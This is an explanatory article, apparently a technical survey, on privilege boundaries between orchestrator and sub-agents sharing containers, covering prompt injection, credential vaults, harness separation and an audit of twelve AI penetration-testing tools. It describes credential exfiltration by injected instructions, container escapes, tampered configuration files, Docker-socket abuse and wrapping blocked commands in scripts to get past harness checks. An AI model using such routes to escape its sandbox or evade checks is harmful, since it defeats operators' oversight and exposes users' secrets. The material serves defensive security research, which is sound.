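# Security of multi-agent systems with shared containers and filesystems: privilege boundaries between orchestrator and sub-agents

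## What agents in one container share, and what they do not

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool (such as a shell command or a web search), reads the result, and repeats this until it produces a final answer. The harness is ordinary software that passes on the model's tool calls and can also refuse them. Many products now use several agents on one job. An orchestrator agent plans the work and divides it among sub-agents, which carry it out and report back.

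The agents usually run their commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes that shares the operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on (the host). "Sandbox" is the broader term for any environment that limits what the code inside it can reach, including containers and virtual machines. Putting the whole team in one container is inexpensive and convenient, because one agent can pick up a file where another left it. But an attacker who gains control of one agent is then already in the same environment as the others. How much harm the attacker can do depends on the system's privilege boundaries, which are lines that a program enforces to stop one party from using another's rights. Only some of the divisions within a team of agents are enforced this way, and people who build these systems disagree about where the enforced boundaries should go.

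### How an orchestrator delegates

Developers usually split a job among agents for reasons that have little to do with security. In OpenAI's version, a "root agent" creates subagents. OpenAI says this is faster, because independent pieces can run at the same time, and helps each subagent focus, because its context (the text a model has in front of it) stays free of unrelated work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also gives each subagent its own context window, system prompt, tool access and permissions.

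Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running customers' agents, is a useful example because its documentation describes what the agents share. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides the service into a session, which is an append-only log of everything that happened; a harness, which calls the model and routes its tool calls; and a sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, each session gets its own fresh Linux container and shares no filesystem state with other sessions, so the sharing relevant here is between agents in the same session.

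Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a system in which each agent works in its own thread, a stream of events with its own conversation history. The orchestrator receives the user's request in the session's primary thread. When it delegates, the platform opens a new thread for the sub-agent, which starts with its own system prompt (the standing instructions its developer wrote) and the task it received. The sub-agent does not see the orchestrator's conversation. Its report is added to the orchestrator's history as a message, but its tool calls, the material it read and its failed attempts stay in its own thread. That thread persists, so the sub-agent still has its earlier turns if the orchestrator sends a follow-up question. A sub-agent cannot delegate to sub-agents of its own, and a session can hold at most 25 child threads at a time.

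A developer can define a sub-agent beforehand, with its own model, system prompt and tools. The orchestrator can also create an "inline agent" as it runs, which uses the orchestrator's model and tools. Inline agents are on by default. A developer who wants to restrict what sub-agents can do has to turn inline agents off, because they have no definitions of their own in which to set limits.

The orchestrator can also write a small program, called a workflow, that runs many agents in phases and feeds the output of one to the next. The orchestrating model does not read what passes between them, so a workflow has less of whatever protection an orchestrator might provide by reviewing its sub-agents' reports.

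### What is common to the session and what belongs to each agent

Anthropic puts the common part in a sentence: "All agents share the same sandbox, filesystem, and vault credentials". (A version from May 2026, Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, had "container" for "sandbox" and called the orchestrator the "coordinator".)

The filesystem includes everything the developer puts there. According to Anthropic's *Adding files*, a developer can upload up to 500 files per session, all mounted in the one sandbox, and later collect the agents' output from a directory there. A developer can also attach a memory store, which appears in the container as a folder. Anthropic's documentation says agents can read and write to the store by default. The store belongs to the developer's workspace, so what an agent writes there can persist after the session ends.

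Agents in one container also share network access. The rules about which hosts the sandbox can reach apply to the whole sandbox, so two agents inside it cannot have different rules. The built-in web search and web fetch tools are a partial exception. They run on Anthropic's servers, and a developer can switch them off for one agent, or restrict them to certain domains, while leaving them on for another. But when a shell command opens a network connection, the connection goes through the sandbox's network and is subject to its rules, whichever agent ran the command.

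An agent cannot necessarily use every credential attached to its session. A credential is a key, password or token that gives its holder access to a service, and a vault is a collection of credentials that the developer attaches to the session. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, vault credentials apply to every thread. However, most agents reach outside services through an MCP server, a service that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and each predefined agent declares its own MCP servers. Anthropic gives the example of a lead agent and a researcher where only the researcher declares the server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The researcher can therefore use the GitHub token in the session's vault, but the lead cannot. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the token to the request, so the token never enters the sandbox. When a credential is stored as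 an environment variable, the sandbox holds a placeholder, and the platform swaps in the real secret as a request leaves. Because all the agents share the sandbox, presumably at least any agent with a shell can use those credentials.

Each agent can have its own conversation history, model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills (reusable packages of know-how). These separations vary greatly in strength, and the separation of tools is the strongest. Anthropic's *Tools* lists eight built-in tools: a shell, five for reading, writing, editing and searching files, and two for the web. All eight are on unless the developer turns some off. Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that the server denies any call to a tool that is not enabled, and nothing the model writes can change that. The tool list is therefore a privilege boundary, but how much it protects depends on what the remaining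 tools can do, and a shell can do most of what the other seven can.

A system prompt is not a security boundary. A developer can write that an agent should read only one file, and the agent will probably comply, but no program checks that it does. Anthropic warns developers that "Model behavior is not a security control". Separate conversation histories also isolate agents less than they seem to. They limit what a model has in its context but not what it can retrieve, so a sub-agent that cannot see another agent's conversation may still be able to open that agent's files.

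### The sales-proposal team

*Multiagent* (Nowicki, 2026), a worked example from Anthropic's cookbook of sample programs, uses a team of four agents to write a two-page sales proposal. The seller is Northstar, a fictional company that sells workflow-automation software. The prospect is Meridian Health, a regional healthcare system with 8,500 employees that would need about 600 seats. The developer mounts nine files in the sandbox: seven case studies of earlier customers, a one-page product description, and a sheet of pricing rules marked as internal. The sandbox has unrestricted internet access.

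| Agent | Is given | Reads | Writes or sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The prospect's profile, from the user | The product description and the sub-agents' reports | Tasks for the sub-agents; the finished proposal, as a file |
| Web researcher | Industry and size | Search results and web pages | A report on priorities, recent moves and pain points, with sources |
| Case-study picker | Industry, size and the priorities the researcher found | The seven case studies | A report naming the two best matches and why they fit |
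| Pricing modeler | Seat count and usage tier | The pricing rules | A report with two or three options and first-year totals |

The researcher and the pricing modeler start at the same time. The case-study picker waits for the researcher, because it scores the case studies against the priorities the researcher returns. Before writing, the orchestrator consults an advisor, a model that has no tools and only comments on the conversation so far.

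The team looks less compartmentalized than it does in the table when you trace how text moves between agents. A sentence on a stranger's web page can enter the researcher's history, then its report, then the orchestrator's history, then the task for the case-study picker, and finally a document that goes to a customer. This can happen even when every agent works as intended, because the team exists to pass information along this path.

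Nowicki gives practical reasons for the split. The pricing modeler should not quote a competitor's price off the web, and the case study library, which might hold hundreds of studies in real use, should not fill up the orchestrator's context. The table lists what each task requires, but each agent's tools would let it reach more than that.

### Two boundaries that share a name

The word "orchestrator" causes confusion in this literature because some authors use it for a program rather than an agent. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., 2026) examines twelve open-source tools that use language models to break into computer systems, as security testers do with the owner's permission. It divides each tool into an "orchestrator" and a "worker". The orchestrator is the software layer that runs the agent's loop, issues the tool calls, stores the memory and enforces any guardrails.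 The worker is the place where the commands run, typically a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux stocked with security tools. In this paper, an attacker who moves from worker to orchestrator breaks out of the place where commands run and into the program that controls it. Nine of the twelve tools support several agents, but the same boundary would exist in a tool with only one.

From here on, "orchestrator" means the agent that plans and delegates, "harness" means the program that runs an agent's loop, and "worker container" means the container where the agents' commands run. A designer might want two different boundaries, one between any two agents (such as the orchestrator and a sub-agent) and one between the harness and the worker container.

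A system can separate the harness from the worker container without separating the agents from each other, or the reverse. Managed Agents originally had little of either separation. Anthropic ran the session, harness and sandbox in a single container, so code the model had written ran next to the credentials. Its engineers later moved the harness out, and the harness now calls the container like any other tool, passing it a name and an input and getting back a string. This firmly separates the harness from the worker container, but the agents still share one filesystem. In other systems, harnesses often still run in the same container as the files they work on, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. A system could also give every agent its own container but leave each agent's harness unprotected inside it.

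An attacker also gains more by getting from the worker container into the harness than by crossing from one agent to another. Crossing from the web researcher to the pricing modeler gives the attacker the pricing modeler's rights. An attacker who gets into the harness controls the program that decides what every agent may do, and no longer needs to cross between agents.

### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

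The case for any of these boundaries rests on the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer stated it in a 1974 paper on the Multics operating system, and Seamons (2017) quotes his wording that every program and every privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Saltzer wanted to reduce the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so that fewer of those interactions can go wrong. By this principle, the pricing modeler should be able to read the pricing rules and very little else, because nobody can check in advance everything that might happen if it had more access, even if nobody expects it to turn malicious.

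Prompt injection makes the principle urgent for agents. It is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a web page about hospital budgets might contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to do something else first. The name echoes SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no separate channel for data. The model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to rank instructions above text that merely resembles them, or mark the data as data.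 The NCSC wrote that all of these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not make it. The agency's technical director thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025).

The NCSC also proposed a comparison with the confused deputy, a program that a party with fewer rights tricks into using its own rights on that party's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it the right to write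 files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files in the same directory were also sensitive, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the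 two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file because he never had one.

The orchestrator of the sales-proposal team is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. It acts for the user, with the user's files and credentials, and it reads text from sub-agents that have read strangers' web pages. If a web page leads a sub-agent to report that the proposal should include the full internal pricing sheet, the orchestrator has the rights to include it, even though the page's author does not. The orchestrator is also easier to mislead than the compiler, which could be misled only through a file name. Anything in a model's context can influence what it does, which is why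 the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

### What the attacker has and wants

From here on, the attacker controls something that one agent reads, such as a web page, a file, or the reply of an outside service. The attacker has no account on the platform, did not write any agent's instructions, and wants to gain the rights of another agent or of the host. Pasquini and colleagues assume much the same attacker, one who controls the machine that a tool is testing, knows nothing beforehand about the tool or its user, and wants to run code on the user's computer.

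For the sales-proposal team, such an attacker might publish an article on what regional hospitals care about and wait for the researcher's search to find it. If the article steers what the researcher does next, the researcher counts as compromised. So does an agent in whose environment the attacker gets code running, for instance because the agent downloaded and ran a script. Running code is worse because a program already running in the container makes no tool calls, so a harness that checks tool calls can't block what it does.

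Pasquini and colleagues argue that a system that limits the damage from deliberate manipulation also limits the damage from accidents, because a planning error or a hallucination can push an agent into the same harmful actions that an attacker would want. This holds even if nobody would go to this trouble over a sales proposal.

A compromised agent can affect the others through files, messages, credentials and network services. The researcher can alter a case study that the picker then reads. The researcher also sends its report to the orchestrator, which passes parts of it on to the picker. If an agent can find a credential in the container, an attacker who controls that agent can use it too. Network services are programs that answer requests over a network, such as a database or the harness's control interface, and they may be unable to distinguish a compromised agent's requests from those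 of another agent in the container.

Because of these routes, an agent's tool list can badly understate its effective authority, which is everything the agent can cause, directly or by influencing another agent or program. The web researcher has no task that involves writing the proposal, but it has considerable influence over what the proposal contains.

Designers have proposed three places for the privilege boundary. Some put it around the whole team, because they consider agents working on one job for one user to be effectively a single party, and they concentrate on isolating the shared container. Others put it between the harness and the worker container. Pasquini and colleagues do this, assuming that the model "will behave arbitrarily and maliciously" and designing the rest of the system to withstand this. Still others want a boundary around each agent, with a program outside the model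 that limits the researcher, the picker and the pricing modeler to the files, tools, credentials and network access that their own tasks need.

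## The case for one boundary around the whole team

The argument for a single boundary is that the agents all work for the same user. In the sales-proposal team, the researcher, the picker and the pricing modeler work on one task with files that the developer chose to give them, and nobody asked them to keep secrets from each other. Operating systems usually treat a person's own programs in a similar way. On an ordinary Linux machine, a person's text editor and spreadsheet both run under that person's account, and either can open the other's files. The system mainly separates different people's accounts. By the same reasoning, agents on one job count as one party, and the main boundary is between them and everyone else.

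OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use separate environments "for users or workloads that must not share data". Sub-agents on a joint task usually have to share data, so by this rule they belong in the same environment.

Hardy's account of the confused deputy also gives the claim some support. Tymshare's compiler was dangerous because it mixed a customer's authority with the company's. If all the agents in a container have the same rights, an attacker who tricks one into acting for another gains nothing. The stranger who wrote the web page still has fewer rights than the team, so the problem remains, but a designer can now deal with it at the edge of the container, where an ordinary program can apply a fixed rule. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that a strong, deterministic box around an agent gives a level of safety and control that nothing else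 can. "Deterministic" means that the same request always gets the same answer, which isn't true when a model judges whether a request looks suspicious.

All this depends on a second rule, that nothing valuable is kept inside the boundary except the files the job needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that shows why. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step asked Claude to send the machine's Amazon Web Services credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Claude resists instructions planted in text it reads much better, but not perfectly. On security company Gray Swan's benchmark of such attacks,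 attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Keeping a credential out of the container protects it from theft by either kind of attack, though not necessarily from misuse.

### Emptying the container

Anthropic's Managed Agents arrived at this design by moving components out of a single container. The first version kept the session log, the harness and the sandbox together. This had advantages, since editing a file took only a direct call to the operating system and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

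The first problems Anthropic describes concerned reliability. When a container failed, its session was lost. When one hung, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a dropped packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held customer data, so in practice they couldn't debug it. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

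An attacker could get the credentials without breaking out of anything, by using a prompt injection to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens found there, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work. Anthropic's engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower rights, which they saw as an obvious mitigation but an unreliable one, because it assumes that the designers know what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving. They decided instead to make the tokens unreachable from the place where generated code runs.

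The harness moved out of the container first. When a container dies now, the harness gets a tool-call error and passes it to the model. If the model retries, the platform can build a new container from a standard recipe. The session log sits outside both the container and the harness. The harness writes each event to the log as it happens, so if the harness crashes, a replacement can read the log and resume from the last event. Keeping the log outside the container also prevents code there from rewriting the record of what it did.

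Repositories needed a separate arrangement because coding agents constantly use Git, the program that tracks versions of source code. When the sandbox starts, the platform uses the repository's access token to make a local copy, then adds the token to the local Git remote, the setting for where Git fetches and sends changes. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token itself. However, a remote is normally a line in a text file inside the repository's folder, and any program in the container could read a token stored there in plain text. Anthropic does not explain how the original arrangement avoided this. By June 2026, it described repository tokens as held in the vault with the others, which would remove the problem.

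The vault and its proxy handle most other services. When an agent calls a tool on an MCP server, the call goes to the proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses that token to find the right credential in the vault, calls the outside service, and returns the result. Even the harness never receives the credential. When a key is stored as an environment variable, the platform swaps it into outgoing requests, and a developer can allow the swap for any host the sandbox may reach. Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network rules are then the only limit on where the secret can go.

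Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports an outside test of the platform, in which the firm created agents and probed from inside the sandbox. It found three network controls: the container could not look up internet addresses, a firewall blocked direct connections, and a proxy checked a signed token on every request before applying the developer's list of approved hosts. The testers removed the proxy settings, tried raw connections, and tried the address where cloud machines often get credentials, but every attempt failed. Pluto concluded that an attacker who fully controls Claude's reasoning still can't steal a vault secret, but can misuse the agent's existing tools, and that data can still leave through channels the developer has approved.

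These results support the boundary, but Pluto also found that developers who follow the quickstart guide get little protection from it. Outgoing network access is unrestricted by default, and the built-in tools run without approval. The sales-proposal team keeps the default network access, so its researcher could send the internal pricing sheet anywhere on the internet without stealing any credentials.

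### The speed gain

Moving the harness out also made the service faster. Anthropic measures this by time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and the model producing its first output. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

In the old design, every session waited for its container to start, clone the repository and boot its processes, even if the agent never ran a command. Now the platform starts a container only when one is needed, and the model can begin reasoning without it.

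The figures therefore support taking the harness out of the container, but they are limited evidence on whether agents should share one. A platform that gave each sub-agent its own container could also start containers on demand. It would have to start one for every agent that ran a command, whereas a shared container has to start only once per session. Sharing therefore reduces startup overhead, presumably by a lot for a team of 25, but the published figures don't measure the reduction.

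### How strong the outer wall is

A single boundary around the whole team needs to be strong, because an attacker who gets through it faces no second one. An ordinary container is the weakest of the usual choices. Programs inside the container have their own view of files and processes, but they still send system calls (requests such as opening a file or starting a process) directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let an attacker out.

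gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a program between the container and the host's kernel. This program does much of a kernel's work itself, so code in the container makes its system calls to gVisor, and far fewer requests reach the host. A virtual machine goes further and has a kernel of its own. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps it apart from the host, and an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor. The price is that a whole machine has to boot. OpenAI recommends isolated computers for running agents' workloads and gives virtual machines as its example.

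Managed Agents uses gVisor. Pluto Security found that the container runs as root, the Linux account with full rights, and with seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls, switched off. Both settings would be alarming in an ordinary container, but Pluto judged them deliberate because gVisor already intercepts the system calls and is the real security boundary. The choice makes sense if that boundary only has to separate the container from what is outside it. Running as root also means that ordinary file permissions can do little to separate the agents inside, since root can read and change almost any file regardless of owner.

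Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three other products. The products differ in what the agent could reach without a boundary and in how well the user can supervise the agent.

| Product | Where commands run | Outer wall | What an agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files for one session |
| Claude Code | The developer's computer | Sandbox provided by the operating system | The local workspace |
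| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | Virtual machine | The folders the user has mounted |

In claude.ai, the chat product, Claude has no access to the user's own computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and its customers from one another. Claude Code had to work with a developer's own files, and at first it asked permission before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then added a sandbox, built on tools for macOS and Linux, which reduced permission requests by 84%. Programs in the sandbox can read files and can write inside the workspace, but they have no network access by default. However, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can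 get a command run without it. Anthropic also expects human supervision to work less well as people move to systems of several agents, which gives its engineers a reason to rely more on the sandbox.

Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands. In its first version, everything ran in a virtual machine, including the agent's loop. The machine could access only two folders on the host, the one the user had selected and Claude's settings folder, and credentials stayed in the host's keychain. No process outside the machine had the authority to grant exceptions. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help diagnose the fault, and kept code execution inside.

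Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network rules on any code the agent runs. That seems right for code, but Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers to the host at the same time, partly because some had to talk to other programs there, such as databases. An agent that can call one of those servers can now act outside the virtual machine through it. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

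A strong boundary also makes it harder to monitor what happens inside. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork appears to that software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterward, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Managed Agents is easier to monitor because every tool call is logged outside the container, though the log records that an agent started a script, not everything the script then did. Outsiders must also largely trust that the boundary is sound. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, welcomed Anthropic's article for this reason, complaining that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

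### What the agents gain by sharing

The most obvious benefit is that agents can hand work over directly. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a lead agent investigating a fault while its sub-agents search the deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets, all on one filesystem. A sub-agent that finds a 50-megabyte log can leave it in place and report the file's name. Without the shared filesystem, the sub-agent would have to send the log in a message, which would put it in a model's context, or use a file-transfer service that a developer had built and secured.

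The main engineering argument for one boundary is that separate containers need extra software to share files, and that software might have flaws. If each agent in the sales-proposal team had its own container, the developer would have to decide which of the nine files went into which container and provide a way to get the finished work out. Anthropic's experience suggests that the flaws will be in this custom software. Across its products, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up, and the component that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written itself.

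The argument is weaker than it first looks, because the boundaries around individual agents don't have to be custom-built. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents, each in its own sandbox built with gVisor, which is already well tested. The agents communicated through a chat server in a separate sandbox. The extra risk in a design like this comes from the connections between the containers, and its size depends on how much the agents need to pass to one another.

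Another reason for sharing a container has weakened. Anthropic says it started with a single container partly because earlier models couldn't manage several execution environments and decide where to send each piece of work. Later models can, and the single container then became the limitation because when it failed, the agent lost the state of everything it was working on.

### Other companies with the same default

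OpenAI made the same choice when it launched its competing Agents API in September 2026. According to *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI runs the harness, while the agent's commands run in a sandbox that the developer can rent from OpenAI or supply. OpenAI says each session in an OpenAI-hosted sandbox has its own workspace. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* explains that the main agent and its subagents share the environment's filesystem within a session, and that creating a subagent does not create another environment. Subagents also inherit the session's MCP tools and the credentials for them. In this, OpenAI goes further than Anthropic, which lets a developer give each predefined agent its own list of MCP servers.

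OpenAI's reasons for the outer boundary closely resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises developers to assume that someone will attempt prompt injection and data theft, and to keep credentials away from where model-generated code runs. When the developer supplies the sandbox, one key must stay inside it to connect to the service. OpenAI acknowledges that generated code can read this key, and has limited the damage by allowing the key only to connect environments.

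LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, describes two arrangements in *Sandboxes*. A developer can run the whole agent inside the sandbox, which resembles working on one's own computer but puts the API keys inside too. Or the agent can run elsewhere and call the sandbox as a tool, which adds a network delay to every command. LangChain tells developers never to put secrets in a sandbox, even short-lived ones with narrow rights. It also notes that files written by one of its sub-agents stay available to the supervisor and the other sub-agents.

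Google also keeps credentials out of the sandbox for the managed agents on its Gemini service, using an egress proxy to add them to outgoing requests. Consistent with the single-wall view, it warns that an agent may use any credential it has access to, so developers should provide only those whose full scope they are willing to grant.

None of this means that agents must share a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes how a developer can give each agent that an orchestrator calls as a tool its own sandbox. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, subagents inherit the user's sandbox policy, but OpenAI's *Subagents* explains how to make a particular one read-only. Because sharing is the default, its popularity is better evidence of convenience than of safety.

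### What one compromised agent can damage

People who favor a single boundary openly accept its main drawback. Anthropic writes that a compromised Claude in Cowork could still damage the contents of the workspace folder. LangChain says that an agent manipulated by an attacker "has full control within" the sandbox. With a team, the damage extends to every agent's work, including the case studies and the pricing rules.

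Anthropic replies that the agent can reach only the workspace until the user connects other services, and that the user decides what goes into the workspace. Cowork lets the user mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without the right to delete. Even less can be at risk in Managed Agents, because the container is disposable and the developer may well have the original files elsewhere. LangChain tells developers to treat everything that leaves the sandbox as untrusted input and to review it before acting on it.

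These measures limit the loss quite well when the danger is that files will be altered or deleted. No agent in the sales-proposal team needs to change a case study, so if the sandbox offered read-only mounts, the developer could protect all seven without interfering with the team's work. Files that one agent writes for another are harder to protect, because a mount that is writable for one agent is writable for every other agent in the container. Read-only mounts also don't keep files secret, since a compromised researcher agent could still read the pricing sheet and send it out.

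A supporter of the single boundary could answer that the developer can run the researcher in its own session, without the company's files, and pass its report to a second session that has the files but no internet access. OpenAI's rule about workloads that must not share data seems to call for this. But that puts a boundary between two members of the team, because treating them as one party was a mistake. A single boundary fits best where all the agents need roughly the same files and read roughly the same outside material, as when several coding agents work on one repository. Isolating those agents from one another would protect very little that a compromised agent couldn't already reach through its own work.

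## The case for separating the controlling software from the place where commands run

Even when agents share everything with each other, the harness should be kept separate from them. It holds the key used to pay for the model, keeps the record of events and controls which tool calls go ahead. Anthropic moved its harness out of the container partly for reliability. Pasquini and colleagues want the same separation for security alone, and they start from the harsher assumption that a determined attacker will eventually run code in the worker container, whatever defenses the model has. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli's slides for a talk on the same work, makes this its first rule: "Assume your worker will be compromised". The designer's task is then to ensure that the attacker finds little of value in the container and can't get beyond it.

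Programmers split software this way long before language models. OpenSSH, the widely used remote login program, handles strangers' network traffic in a process with few rights and keeps the powerful rights in a separate process, so a flaw in the first gives an attacker little. Agent developers mostly began by trusting the model instead. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, argues that agents acquired many of an operating system's functions within three years but treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that any running program may be hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise urges developers to harden the whole system and accept that some of its parts, including the model, are unreliable.

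### The audit of twelve security-testing tools

Tools that test other people's computers are a good way to check this assumption, because they have to connect to untrusted machines. Pasquini and colleagues examined twelve such open-source tools in their default settings, with the optional protections switched on. The most popular, STRIX, had about 26,000 GitHub stars in June 2026, and the least popular had fewer than 400. The attacker controlled only the machine that the tool was testing.

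The attacker first had to get code running in the worker container. Pasquini and colleagues found that current models recognize most injected instructions, so they used none. Instead, they placed a program on the target machine that seemed necessary for the job, along with documents that made it look ordinary. The agents usually inspected the program before running it but found nothing alarming, because it did what its documentation promised and the dangerous part was a hidden flaw of a kind that honest programmers also introduce.

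The researchers tested ten tools with six models and three such traps, and the attack succeeded in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model declined to do a security test at all. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they tested reconstructions of the tools, made by copying each tool's prompts and tool interfaces into a common framework. They left out two tools they couldn't reconstruct faithfully. But the result is so lopsided that these limits hardly affect it.

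An attacker running code in the worker container could reach secrets, such as API keys or the records of earlier jobs, in eleven of the twelve tools. In ten tools the attacker could keep control from one session to the next, and in ten the attacker could escape to the host.

It is less clear how many tools let the attacker run any code on the host. The paper's text gives eight, while its summary table appears to mark nine. The tool-by-tool account supports eight, with five complete escapes from a container and three tools that have no sandbox, so the agent's code already runs on the host. It also describes a partial escape from a tool called RedAmon, which may be the ninth.

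### How the boundaries failed

The three tools without a sandbox had no boundary for an attacker to cross. Several others run the harness and the agents' commands in one container that also holds the API keys, which exposes the keys for no benefit because the commands don't need them. The tools that did have a boundary are more instructive, because an attacker got through at the points where the developers had deliberately let something pass.

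In PentestGPT, the weak point was a configuration file. The tool uses Claude Code as its harness and keeps Claude Code's settings in storage that outlives the container, so users don't have to set everything up again after a restart. The account that runs the agent's commands also owns that storage. Claude Code reads the settings in every session, and they can include commands for it to run automatically. Anyone who can change the file can therefore choose what the controlling program runs.

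RedAmon had a similar problem with a shared source directory. It keeps the source code of its MCP servers in a host folder that programs in the worker container can write to. If an attacker alters that code, the change persists after the user destroys and rebuilds the container, because the folder is outside it. RedAmon runs this code only in the worker container, so the attacker gains a lasting foothold there but no new rights.

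RedAmon's containers also shared one internal key. The platform's services accept the key as proof that a request comes from another part of the platform, and they don't check whose data the request concerns. The worker runs in its own container, but it holds the key because it needs to talk to those services. Code running there can therefore access nearly everything outside the container, including every user's saved conversations, which may include the machines they were testing and the passwords they typed into the chat.

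AIRecon's harness runs on the host, and its control service requires no login. The worker container shares the host's network, so an attacker inside the container can send the harness messages that look as if the user had typed them. The model follows these messages, though it might have treated the same text from a web page as untrusted. One of AIRecon's tools runs code in the harness itself, so the attacker can use it to run code on the host.

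Some containers have so many rights that an attacker hardly needs such mistakes. PentAGI and DarkMoon give a container access to the interface that controls Docker, the software that runs the containers. Code inside that container can then use Docker to start a new one with the host's whole disk attached. PentAGI's quickstart settings turn this access on, so many users presumably never chose it.

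### Checks on the model's proposed commands

Seven of the twelve tools check what the model proposes to do. Pasquini and colleagues got around the checks in all seven.

RedAmon, for example, has a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and financial institutions, that are off-limits to its agents. It checks the target against the list when the user sets up a job, and during the job a second model judges whether each tool call is within scope. Both checks happen in the harness, so neither applies to an attacker's code in the worker container, which can open network connections without making tool calls. The user probably wouldn't notice these connections without reading the container's raw system logs, because the interface shows only activity that goes through the harness.

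Even when commands went through the harness, an agent could get a blocked command past the checks by writing it into a script and running the script. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) relates such gaps to complete mediation, the principle that every access to a protected resource must be checked. A conventional computer has several layers where a designer can place checks, including the kernel and the network, but an agent has no such layers of its own above the tool call. A policy that covers only tool calls can therefore miss much of what follows from them.

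The developers of at least some of these tools wanted to guard against attackers as well as the model's own mistakes. CAI has filters against prompt injection, and xalgorix looks for disguised commands, which makes sense only if somebody is trying to deceive the agent.

Harness checks help considerably against attacks that work by persuading the model. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) tested six coding harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 23 tasks with misleading material planted around them. It compared runs with a protection switched on and off, using the same model throughout, and counted how many of the attacker's goals and how many of the user's requirements the agent fulfilled.

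| Protection | Attacker's goals achieved (percentage points) | User's requirements met (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| List of blocked commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Limits on file paths | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |

Each protection was tested on a different set of tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Blocking dangerous commands improved the agents' work because some attacks would also have spoiled it, for instance by putting a secret key in a report. A developer who can't move the harness yet should turn on the command lists, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents could still reach forbidden operations through permitted commands. Network isolation came closest to stopping the attacks, cutting their success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing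 a bad command.

### Lasting control through code and through memory

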